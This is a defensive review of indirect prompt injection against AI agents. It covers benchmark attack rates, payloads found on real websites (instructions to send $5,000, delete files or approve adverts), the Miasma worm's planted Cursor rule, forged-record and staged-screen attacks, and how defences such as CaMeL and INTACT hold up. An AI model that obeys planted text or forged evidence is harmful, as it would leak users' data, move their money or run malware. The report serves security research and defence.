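An attacker can usually try more than once, so the chance of eventual success can be higher than 4.7%. Hofer and colleagues made four versions of each attack and ran each version six times. With universal TAP, at least one try worked on 30.0% of the pairs. The researchers describe this as success within four attempts, but the figure must include the repeated runs, because four single tries at an average of 4.7% could succeed on at most 18.8% of the pairs.

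The per-try rate can also overstate how many pairs attacks reach. If each of the 24 tries on every pair had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attacks would have reached more than two thirds of the pairs. They reached far fewer because some tasks were much easier to attack than others. TAP attacks made for one pair had almost the same per-try rate as universal ones, but reached only about 14% of the pairs because they kept succeeding on the same few. Which statistic matters therefore depends on whether the attacker wants one particular victim or any victim.

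The success rate also depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. When GPT-5 mini wrote the universal attacks in place of GPT-5, their success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, partly because attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks. When GPT-5 mini found no working attack, its final answer was often a refusal or an empty text, and some of its answers included a warning to the target not to trust them. A developer who tests an agent with a weak or reluctant attacker may conclude that the agent is safe when a better attacker would succeed.

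The kind of text that worked also depended on the target. Commands that claimed special authority worked well against Qwen3-4B but largely failed against GPT-5. The attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like part of the task. One was a bill containing the attacker's payment details, and another presented a harmful action as a prerequisite for the user's request. GPT-5 flagged the bill's account number as odd and asked for confirmation, but still included the payment details in its plan.

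Hofer and colleagues don't count each kind, so this observation rests on examples. It fits the robot experiments, in which some planners ignored a planted command but accepted false records with the same goal. GPT-5 often stopped to ask its user for more details, which usually made the attack fail. In real use, a user might answer and let the agent continue.

### One model, two very different scores

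GPT-5 did much worse in *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from August 2026. Language models wrote its test environments as working programs, so that people didn't have to build each one by hand. An attacking program then searches for text fields that an outsider can fill in and the agent can later read. It runs the user's task without an attack and keeps only the fields that the agent reads, giving priority to those read early. The benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 environments. The tasks take 15.6 steps on average, compared with 4.2 in AgentDojo.

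For each task, the program writes an instruction for the agent and plants it in six standard wordings. "Basic combined" is a wording that earlier benchmarks had already used. The last column averages the study's rates for all six:

| Model | Basic combined | Most successful wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 59.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 63.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2% | 75.6% | 47.7% |
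| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.7% | 43.2% | 26.8% |

A developer who tested GPT-5 only with the familiar wording would have measured a 1.2% success rate, probably one success in 85 tasks. Models may well have learned to recognize that wording without learning to resist the attack. Newer models were not consistently safer. One wording, called "reasoning criteria" in the study, succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4.1 (45.0% vs. 30.4%), and more often against Gemini 3.1 Pro than against Gemini 2.5 Pro (63.2% vs. 32.7%).

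Qwen3-4B has the lowest average attack success rate, but it completed only about 38% of the users' tasks. Mou and colleagues attribute the low attack success rate to the model's weakness at following instructions, so it is not a sign of good security.

The attack success rate against GPT-5 was 59.1% in ToolHazard and 4.7% in the AgentDojo tests. The difference between the attackers makes this gap hard to explain, because ToolHazard had the higher rate with fixed wordings, while Hofer and colleagues' attacker could revise its text after seeing the agent's replies. The tasks, the tools and the attackers' goals also differed, and any of these could explain the gap. The scoring differed too, since ToolHazard splits each of the attacker's goals into several conditions and appears to give partial credit. A rate of 59.1% therefore need not mean that 59.1% of attacks achieved everything the attacker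 wanted.

Comparisons within ToolHazard are easier to trust. Using one of the six wordings throughout, ToolHazard found that attacks worked better when the agent met them early in its task, and when they came near the end of a tool's output. They also worked better in free text than in structured formats such as JSON. Test designers make all of these choices, sometimes without thinking about them.

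Mou and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and warn against treating its rates as estimates of real-world risk. Its environments are simulated and cover only the subjects in the two task collections that the language models started from.

### Attacks that the agent never reads

An attack can succeed only if the agent comes across the planted text and then acts on it:

P(success) = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent acts on it | agent reads it)

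Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against each of two agents. The first always reads the planted text and acts on it 20% of the time. The second reads the text only 25% of the time, but acts on it in 80% of those cases. The second agent is far easier to fool once it reads the text, and its attack success rate would rise sharply if a better search tool led it to the text more often.

This happens in practice. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests of indirect attacks on agents that do legal work. The open model OSS-120B was hijacked less often than OpenAI's GPT models, at 30.9%, although it had weaker safety training. It could not handle long contexts well and missed some of the planted material. The results for other models ranged widely:

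| Model and agent software | Success rate of indirect attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code SDK | 9.5% |

The attack success rates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed similar when the models ran in a different agent program, OpenClaw, so the model seems to matter more than the agent program here. The same was true on average in TrojanBench, the collection of poisoned repositories.

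ToolHazard excludes environments in which the agent would not have met any planted text during its tasks. Of the 191 environments that passed the quality checks, Mou and colleagues kept 88 for testing and training. This selection makes the benchmark a more direct measure of how agents treat what they read. But a real attacker who plants text without first watching the agent would succeed less often than the published rates, because in many attempts the agent would never read the text.

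Results also depend on how researchers classify runs in which the agent does only part of what the attacker wanted. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 attacks on DeepSeek's agent software, judged by two methods. The two methods gave similar rates of complete success, 5.6% and 5.3% of runs. Including partial successes raised the totals to 7.6% under one method and 12.6% under the other.

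By the first method, the agent openly refused in 68.4% of runs. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model but the attack did not succeed, even partially. The assessment sensibly recommends reviewing these runs, because an agent could have adopted a false belief without taking the specific action the test checked for.

### People as attackers

Automated attackers tend to search for variations on ideas they already have, so developers also invite people to attack their systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The competition ran in the last quarter of 2025 and five more times by August 2026.

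Participants try to plant text that makes leading models do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. The tasks involve coding, operating a computer and using other tools, and the organizers aim to make them as difficult as the work current models do. Gray Swan has also set up a three-week contest with large prizes in which people attack complete commercial agents. Its results should be a better guide to the products people use, because a company's agent software can block or limit actions the model alone would take.

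Hofer and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dziemian and others on a large public competition of this kind. Every model family was vulnerable, and more capable models were at best slightly more robust. However, 95 attacks that had worked against a Qwen model failed against every closed model, so attackers can't count on text developed against an open model working on a closed one.

Competitions are good for showing that a weakness exists, but less useful for estimating how often an ordinary user's agent would fail, because participants choose their targets, drop attacks that don't work and keep trying until one works.

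### Thousands of attacks that are really a few

Developers use red-team tests both to score an agent and to collect successful attacks, which they then train the agent to resist. The second use assumes that an attacking program that succeeds more often will also find more weaknesses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *PIPETTE* and found the opposite.

They compared two attacking programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which trains a language model to write planted commands. For every goal, the model writes a group of candidate texts. A candidate earns a reward *r* of 1 if it hijacks the agent and 0 if it doesn't. The training then compares each reward with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

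A = (r − μ) / σ

The model becomes more likely to write candidates with a positive A. If two of eight candidates succeed, each success has an A of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The formula gives a reworded old trick the same credit as a new one, so once a model has found one trick, training does little to push it toward others.

Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed their program meeting the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A typical trick, telling the agent that its user's task is already complete, can be phrased in thousands of ways.

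The comparison used Qwen3-4B as the target, with 560 practice tasks. After collecting attacks, the researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen:

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate while collecting attacks | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst hijacking rate after training | 47.5% | 27.5% |

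The larger collection left the agent easier to hijack than the smaller one did, and Zorz reports that the same happened in three of the four set-ups the team tried. The two collections came from different programs, so they differed in more than size, and the result doesn't show that adding attacks to a given collection does harm. It also doesn't show that training on more attacks made the agent worse than no training. The rates in the last row are 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and a gap of eight could partly be luck. The researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks worked on them when the model had no defence.

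He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. By their measure, both collections added little that was new after an early point. Their own program, PIPETTE, breaks successful attacks down into reusable components and gives an extra reward when a new attack can't be explained by the components it has already found.

PIPETTE also shows that testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who could watch the agent and rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. These tasks were harder to defend than the full set, so the attackers' persistence explains only part of the gap.

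He and colleagues point out that people use "adaptive" both for an attacker who knows what the defence is and for one who keeps revising the attack against the live agent. A claim that a product withstood adaptive attacks is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attacker the testers used.

A count of attacks has a similar problem, because an agent that has resisted 7,000 attacks may have faced only variations on a few ideas. Also, all of the attacks in this study were planted instructions, so even a varied set would not show how the agent handles false evidence.

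### What companies have found on the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted text in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google first searched for well-known phrases, such as commands for a model to ignore its instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious passage, and people checked the results.

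The remaining text included pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away. Some website owners wanted assistants to add relevant context to their summaries. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and others contained instructions for agents to delete files, but these attempts were mostly crude and looked like individuals' experiments. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

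Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of cases behind this percentage, so it is hard to say how much the increase matters. The archive also leaves out most social media.

The same month, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described more alarming examples from ten live websites, which the security company Forcepoint found by watching for four phrases, including "If you are an LLM". One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a particular account. Others contained instructions to reveal secret keys, delete files or credit the site's owner. Several included fake marks of authority, such as labels that imitate system messages.

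Sewani concludes that attackers are using the technique as a weapon. The ten examples show that people are publishing such commands, but Sewani reports no case in which an agent obeyed one. Some look like jokes, such as a request for a poem about corn and another to repeat the word "cows".

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, had described twelve cases in March 2026, including commands to buy running shoes, wipe a database, call a job candidate extremely qualified and write only positive reviews of a spa. At least one website appears in both companies' lists, so the 22 cases are not all separate. In Unit 42's wider data, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past automatic content checks (9.5%).

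Unit 42 also reported an advertisement for "military glasses" that seems to have been written partly for an AI reviewer. The page contained hidden commands to approve the advertisement and a false statement that a compliance team had already checked it. It also tried to close the data record the reviewer was reading and insert a forged result marked as approved, much like the forged records that fooled coding agents. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertising reviewer.

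### A worm in more than a hundred repositories

In June 2026, the Miasma worm, malicious software that spreads by itself, stole passwords and access keys and used them to plant copies of itself in other projects. One branch spread through published software packages. Another, which SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* documents, was inserted directly into the source code of projects on GitHub.

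On 3 June the attacker added the same files to five of one developer's projects within 49 seconds and described the change as a routine update. SafeDep, a software security company, found 123 repositories with the same pattern, including some of Microsoft's. In one Microsoft repository, the attacker used a contributor's stolen access key and backdated the change to 2020.

The files gave the worm five ways to start. Settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the editor VS Code ran it automatically when someone opened the project. A fourth change ran it whenever a person or agent ran the project's tests. The fifth was a written rule that told the agent in the coding tool Cursor to run the worm, claiming that the project's setup required it.

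With the three automatic settings, the surrounding software would have run the program before the model had read anything, so no model was deceived. The altered test command relied on ordinary work, like the poisoned tests in CIPR. Only the Cursor rule targeted a model's judgment, and it was a command with a false reason. Staging mattered more for hiding the change from people, who saw an old date or a dull description.

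Eight days after the attack, SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* again counted 123 infected repositories, now across 56 accounts and 665 branches. The matching totals are misleading because some owners had cleaned up their repositories and a new search had found other victims. Most of the cleaned repositories belonged to organizations with a security team. Dataminr, a threat-tracking company, reported that on 9 June somebody published what they claimed was the worm's complete code, with support for attacking 15 coding agents.

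The attackers' accounts held hundreds of repositories for stolen data, so the worm worked. SafeDep counted infected projects, not how many developers opened one or how many thefts began with an AI agent. The company also could not confirm how the attacker first got in, although a stolen access key is the most likely explanation.

### Why false evidence rarely appears in the counts

Most of the published cases are commands. All ten of Sewani's examples are commands, some with forged marks of authority, and so are eleven of Unit 42's twelve. The exception is a gambling site that falsely claimed, in plain view at the bottom of the page, to be the official site of a well-known betting company and the only trusted source. Miasma includes one command and four ways of running code without persuading a model.

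Google and Forcepoint found their cases by searching for phrases that commands contain, so their results don't show that attackers seldom use false evidence. Suppose the web held 1,000 pages with planted commands and 1,000 with planted false evidence, and a search caught 80% of the commands but only 1% of the false evidence. It would find 800 commands and 10 cases of false evidence, making commands seem to account for almost 99% of the attacks.

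When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched résumés for any hidden text, by contrast, they found few commands. This may not hold for the rest of the web, because job applicants have their own reasons to hide a list of skills. Searching for hidden text would also miss many planted prompts, since 37.8% of those in Unit 42's data were in plain view.

Unit 42 labeled 85.2% of its cases "social engineering," but that figure doesn't show how many used staged surroundings. The label covers commands that claim authority or urgency as well as false statements, and the company applied it even to the request for the word "cabbage" five million times.

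Like the false comments in the ticket example, the gambling site's wording contains nothing for a monitor to flag. A monitor could detect the false claim only if it had information about which site is official. The agent's log may not help either, because a misled agent can follow its instructions, finish the task and record nothing unusual.

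## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most defences against indirect prompt injection are meant to stop agents from obeying strangers' commands, and forged records get past many of them. Tracking the source of every piece of data can stop forgeries, but in a test by Choi and colleagues, the strictest version also kept the agent from finishing most of its ordinary tasks. False evidence is harder to stop than forgeries because none of these defences checks whether a statement is true.

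### What each kind of defence checks

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt and the user outrank anything in an email or a web page. The model applies this ranking itself and can get it wrong. A filter on incoming text is a separate classifier that looks for commands in tool results before the agent's model reads them. A check on actions uses another model to judge, before the agent acts, whether its next action fits the user's request.

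Other defences restrict the agent without trying to recognize an attack. An agent with a fixed plan chooses its steps before it reads anything an outsider wrote. In a two-model design, a model without tools reads the untrusted text, and the model that controls the tools never does. Permission rules limit which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, for example by allowing payments only to people the user has paid before.

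Provenance tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and copies it to anything derived from that data, so ordinary software can check the labels before each action. Randomised identifiers add an unpredictable string to field names or button numbers, so outsiders can't easily imitate them in advance.

### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design, combines a fixed plan, two models and provenance tracking. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

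1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends a message there. The program already contains the subject and the text of the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first step and labels the email as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and must reply with an email address.
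4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it untrusted too, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter applies a rule. If the user already trusts the address, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Each rule is a small program that allows or denies a tool call.

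Suppose the email contains a command to forward the inbox to a stranger. The command never reaches the planning model, and the second model has no tools, so the command can't add a forwarding step to the program. The attacker can't change the subject or the text of the reminder either, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows with a formal version of a similar task.

The attacker can still put a false address for Bob in the email. Under the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, which had no labels, the reminder would go to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address is still labelled untrusted when the program tries to use it, so the user is asked whether to send the reminder. That helps only if the user knows Bob's address or looks it up.

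Labels also protect private data. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), planted text in an email makes the second model quote the user's private notes in a reply, which the program then sends. The attack adds no tool calls. If the interpreter labels the notes and any answer based on them as private, it can detect the leak before sending the reply.

### Forged records against seven defences

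Choi and colleagues compared these methods on an extended version of the AgentDojo benchmark. They kept its 935 planted commands and 96 of its user tasks, and added 108 attacks that forge trusted records. Every agent ran on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already trained to rank instructions.

Planted commands succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence, and at most 0.7% of the time with one. Forged data did far better:

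| Defence | Version tested | Success with forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None added | GPT-5.2 alone | 49.1% |
| Filter on incoming text | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 50.0% |
| Check that actions fit the request | LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | IsolateGPT | 40.7% |
| Randomised identifiers | Random strings in field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model for untrusted text | CaMeL without labels | 25.0% |
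| Provenance tracking | CaMeL, normal setting | 23.1% |
| Permission rules | Progent | 22.2% |
| Strict provenance tracking | CaMeL, strict setting | 0% |

Each attack here counts for almost a percentage point, so the gap between permission rules and randomised identifiers is only seven attacks. The 0.2% for planted commands is also weaker evidence about training than it seems, because AgentDojo's commands are well known and GPT-5.2 did far worse against the attacks in DTap's legal tasks.

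The input filter, which looks for commands, missed all 108 forgeries, although it caught 326 of the 935 planted commands.

The action check approved 94 of the 108 attacks and sent the other 14 to a human reviewer. It gave the right reason for only one of those 14, so a reviewer who relied on its explanations would usually have looked in the wrong place. The check failed because the agent's actions, such as running what seemed to be the maintainer's fix, fit the request.

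A fixed plan has a similar weakness. If the plan is to read the comments, find the maintainer's fix and run it, a forged comment changes what the agent runs without changing any of those steps. Choi and colleagues suspect that IsolateGPT did slightly better than the undefended agent because the part that carries out the steps focused more on how a tool's output should look.

A separate model that reads untrusted text without access to tools can't act directly on a misreading. But it can still mistake a forged sender for a real one and return the wrong name, which the program then uses. CaMeL's normal setting should have caught many of these errors, but a bug removed the provenance labels whenever the second model extracted a value. The 23.1% is therefore a poor guide to how well ordinary provenance tracking can work.

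Progent blocked attacks when its rules covered the detail the attacker had forged, and let them through otherwise. Writing rules precise enough for every tool takes a lot of work, and Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate them automatically with high accuracy.

With randomised identifiers, the model learned not to rely on a forged field that lacked the right string. Most attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank history. When the user asked for a total, the agent added up everything, including the false item with the wrong string.

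In the separate test of how models read records, random strings cut the attack success rate on JSON from more than 30% to at most 3.0%, even when the attacker guessed the string. On web pages, the strings worked only while they stayed secret, and attackers who guessed correctly succeeded 60.0% to 100% of the time. The method also needs named fields or numbered elements, so it can't protect free text.

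Removing suspicious punctuation from outsiders' text also reduced forgeries, but it damaged web addresses and file paths that the agent needed. The models' accuracy on ordinary JSON questions fell by about 10 to 17 percentage points.

### What the protection costs

The most secure setting in the AgentDojo comparison was also by far the most expensive in lost work:

| Defence | Success with forged data | Ordinary tasks completed |
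|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Randomised identifiers | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Permission rules (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict provenance tracking (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

Under strict tracking, the agent finished about 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 when undefended. Strict tracking follows untrusted data that influences a step indirectly, as well as data the step uses. For example, if a program sends a reply only when an email mentions a deadline, the stranger who wrote the email has helped decide whether the reply is sent. Much useful work depends on outsiders' text in this way.

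Choi and colleagues had also extended CaMeL's rules to cover untrusted data in the agent's final answer. That may explain part of the loss, since a summary of a stranger's email consists of such data. A developer with less sensitive tasks could relax the rule, but some false answers would then get through.

Other forms of provenance checking also have practical problems. *AGATE* (2026) found that content is difficult to trace when an agent rewrites a detail before using it, or has a legitimate reason to reuse an outsider's words.

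Randomised identifiers look like the best trade-off for most developers. They stopped about two fifths of the forgeries that would otherwise have succeeded, lowered utility by roughly three points, and required no hand-written rules. They would still be a weak safeguard for an agent that can move large sums of money.

### A plan that has to allow for a changing screen

CaMeL's planning model writes its program in advance, which is much harder when the agent has to work through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A second model identifies what is on the screen, and ordinary software picks the matching branch. The programs averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo's tasks.

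An attacker can't add a step to such a program, but can stage the screen so that the program takes the wrong branch. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already has a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

Foerster and colleagues tried two cross-checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code exposed the trick in static advertisements, because the code contained the word "Advertisement". It failed with interactive advertisements, where the attacker could replace that label. Asking an independent model for a second opinion didn't reliably separate false cookie notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks, and it also failed to detect a picture with altered pixels. Agreement between the checkers was weak evidence of safety because the attacker could influence everything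 they looked at.

CaMeL's labels are hard to apply here because a click at the same point on the screen might close a window or buy a car. The researchers left the labels and rules out of their tests, so a version with good rules might resist more attacks than the one they tested.

According to the paper, the defence keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, the defended agent completed 62 (57%) within five attempts but only 31 in a single attempt. A user who can't tell which of the five attempts worked should expect something closer to the single-attempt result. The defended agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for.

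### INTACT expects the model to be fooled

A web agent could also be safe if a fooled model had little power to do harm. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) presents INTACT, a system built on this idea.

As a page loads, INTACT records which company's script created or changed each element, such as a button, link or text field. Browsers don't normally keep this record. Of the elements that outsiders had created or changed on 1,270 real pages, browsers' standard method attributed 58.7% to the site itself.

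INTACT then finds the part of the page that seems relevant and shows it to the model one element at a time. The model also receives the user's request and a log of earlier steps, but no text from any other element. The model can answer only whether the task needs this element and what to do with it.

Ordinary software carries out a step only if the type of page element allows it. A paragraph has no click action, whatever its text, so a planted note can't trigger a button elsewhere on the page. The software asks the user before the agent acts on anything a third party created or changed.

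To test this, Iqbal planted attacks on copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model, GPT-6-luna, to follow them. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 797 attacks (73.1%). INTACT's planner let through 140 (12.8%), each of which could at most trigger a request for the user's consent.

Notes that told the agent to click something else on the page got through in 8 of 545 cases. Attackers' own form fields and buttons got through in 132 of 546, usually because a button marked "Continue" looked like a normal next step. In none of these did the agent copy the data that the attacker wanted, because the model deciding on the attacker's field never received that data.

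Iqbal didn't test INTACT against the forged button number that fooled Claude in Chrome, but that attack should fail because the model never reads or writes such numbers.

INTACT raised the median planning time from 2.5 to 83.2 seconds and roughly doubled the cost per task, to $0.0045. Iqbal estimates that running more of the model calls in parallel would cut the median to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

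A language model that judged the plans found 40 tasks (3.7%) for which only the conventional plan was good enough. This probably understates the loss, because the judge's ratings were inconclusive for roughly a third of the plans and nobody carried the plans out to see whether they worked. The judge also rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones.

INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. In 22 of these, it treated the site's own file-storage address as a third party, so some of the questions would puzzle a user. The study did not test how people respond to the questions.

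Two of INTACT's limits matter particularly for staged surroundings. It trusts whatever the site itself delivers, so a false review stored on a shop's own server counts as the shop's content. It also can't compare values in different elements, because it keeps them separate to stop one stranger's text from influencing other decisions. The agent therefore can't check one claim against another, which is how a careful reader might notice that something is wrong.

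### AgentVisor reviews each tool call

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) leaves the agent as it is and adds a second model to review its tool calls. The reviewer receives the system prompt, the user's request and a short summary of earlier steps, but not the emails or web pages that the agent has read, so commands in them can't reach it directly.

The reviewer checks whether each call uses a tool that suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified or what earlier steps established. If a call fails review, the reviewer explains why and the agent gets one chance to revise it. The revised call runs without another review, although the agent writes it from the summary, not from the outsider's original text.

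Ying and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 0.65% with the AgentVisor reviewer. In their AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o as the agent, the most effective planted command succeeded 45.14% of the time without a defence and 0.69% of the time with AgentVisor. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.0% of AgentDojo's tasks both with and without AgentVisor.

In a separate comparison, agents under indirect attack completed 66.67% of their users' tasks when they had a chance to revise, but only 13.33% when the reviewer just blocked suspicious calls. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long with AgentVisor as without it.

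All the indirect attacks in these tests were planted commands, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Forged data could be harder to stop. If an agent has mistaken a stranger for the maintainer, the summary of earlier steps may contain the same mistake, and a reviewer that compares the next call with that summary will find no mismatch. The action check in the comparison on GPT-5.2 saw the full context and still approved most of the forgeries.

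### Correct labels on false statements

Even an error-free provenance system records only who wrote something, not whether it is true. If a user asks an agent to run a stranger's project, a rule against acting on the stranger's setup notes would prevent the agent from doing the job, but allowing it would also let through any false claims the notes contain about packages.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how much damage false statements can do in an agent's memory when they contain no commands. One false statement was that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. The statements made up 1.2% of the memory, yet accuracy on LongMemEval, a test of questions about past conversations, fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A screening system that had caught 83.2% of planted commands in another test refused none of the 360 false memories, because it had no way to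 check facts such as the number of playlists.

The attacker in this experiment knew which questions to expect, and that helps explain the size of the drop. But the attacker wrote the statements in one pass, without testing them on the system.

The memory system ranked stored items by adding their similarity to the question and a score for trust in the source. At the default setting, trust could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The attacker had worded the false memories like the expected questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the trust score made no measurable difference.

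Karunanidhi then gave trust more weight. In a collection where most of the outside material was harmless, accuracy under attack rose from 31.67% to 70.00%. In another, where the true answers came from outside sources, the same setting excluded every useful memory for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.17%. An agent that has to learn from strangers' pages or setup notes would likewise do very badly if it distrusted all of them.

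Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from each kind of source, instead of lowering the scores of outside material. Nobody has yet tested that design.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) restricts what an outside statement can be used for:

authority of a memory = min(level its content suggests, level of its source)

Text from outside sources has the lowest level, "description", even if it imitates the user. Only an endorsement from someone with authority over the agent, such as its user, can raise that level, so repeating the text doesn't help the attacker. Similarly, extra clues from one attacker can't raise a careful agent's belief above a certain limit.

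This should help against a planted rule disguised as the user's preference, but not when the agent needs only a description to make its choice. A false description of a package, an apartment or a job applicant can lead to a bad choice even if it isn't presented as authoritative.

### Checking with an independent source

An agent can check a statement against a source that the statement's author could not have written, but it first has to know who wrote that source. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) recommends signatures and verified accounts for this, because a note in a message about who sent it is part of the content and an attacker can forge it. Signatures and verified accounts can prove that a message came from the maintainer's account, but not that the maintainer is right or that nobody has stolen the account.

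The evidence on checking is mixed. It helped research agents against a single planted page but not against several that supported one another. Bagmar and Saraf's package checker caught nearly every kind of attack it was built for. Cross-checks failed against false cookie notices, where the second source was also within the attacker's reach.

### Asking the user about the goal

An agent that isn't sure what its user wants can ask the user, and a planted note can't change the answer. GPT-5 foiled many of Hofer and colleagues' attacks by asking such questions, although agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked any.

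The user has to be able to answer the question in an approval prompt. Such prompts failed against forged records because they repeated the agent's misreading. The question "Do you want this server open to the internet?" avoids that problem because the answer doesn't depend on who wrote a comment. But a question like this would not have stopped the 0DIN attack, because the user did want a working project and the harm came from the steps the agent took to produce it.

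Frequent questions also wear people down. CaMeL's developers list this among its drawbacks, and Willison mentions a security researcher, Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while tired from jet lag. In INTACT's results, 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks would have needed no questions, which suggests that an agent can keep them fairly rare. None of these studies measured how often real users stop a staged attack when an agent asks about their goal.

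### Limiting authority

Limiting an agent's authority has the best experimental support of these remedies. Progent more than halved the success rate of forged data, with modest drawbacks, and INTACT kept most attacks from producing any step. Neither defence required the software to check whether a statement was true.

The limits have to apply to everything the agent can do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Ring-0 by Default* that coding agents run with the full authority of the user's account by default. In their experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, each tool had its own access checks, so an agent could write to a file through the command line after its file tool had blocked the write. Helper agents also inherited the permissions of the agent that started them.

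Even well-enforced limits can't prevent harm within the task. They can keep a harmful package away from the user's passwords, but they can't stop a shopping assistant from making a manipulated recommendation.

### Keeping actions reversible

An agent that can undo its work does less damage when it is fooled. Computer systems have long used transactions, which group several changes so that the system can cancel all of them if one goes wrong. Li, Huang and colleagues compared agents with a checklist of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms and found 65 missing, including transactions. Some coding agents can return the code and the conversation to an earlier point, which helps when the damage is confined to the project folder.

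On the web, an undo button would leave much of the damage in place. INTACT's records divide effects into local changes, which the browser can reverse; external effects, such as requests to a server, which nobody can recall; and effects that may or may not be reversible, depending on the case. Of the 797 attacks that the conventional planner followed, 749 had external effects.

No one has directly tested how much making an agent's actions reversible reduces the harm from staged surroundings. Reversibility seems most useful for changes to files and stored memories, provided that someone notices the problem.

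### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google expect

In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI called prompt injection one of the most significant risks it defends against. It said the problem, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). But it was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly could keep reducing the risk in practice (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*).

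Anthropic took a similar view when it published results for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It said that a 1% attack success rate was a real improvement but still left a meaningful risk, and that no browser agent was immune.

Google's clearest statement in this material is older and more limited. In their 2025 paper introducing CaMeL, which Willison quotes, Google DeepMind researchers say that prompt injection is not solved. Their reasons are that users have to write and maintain the rules, and that the system adds to users' workload. The researchers were assessing one defence, so their view is weaker evidence of what the company expects now.

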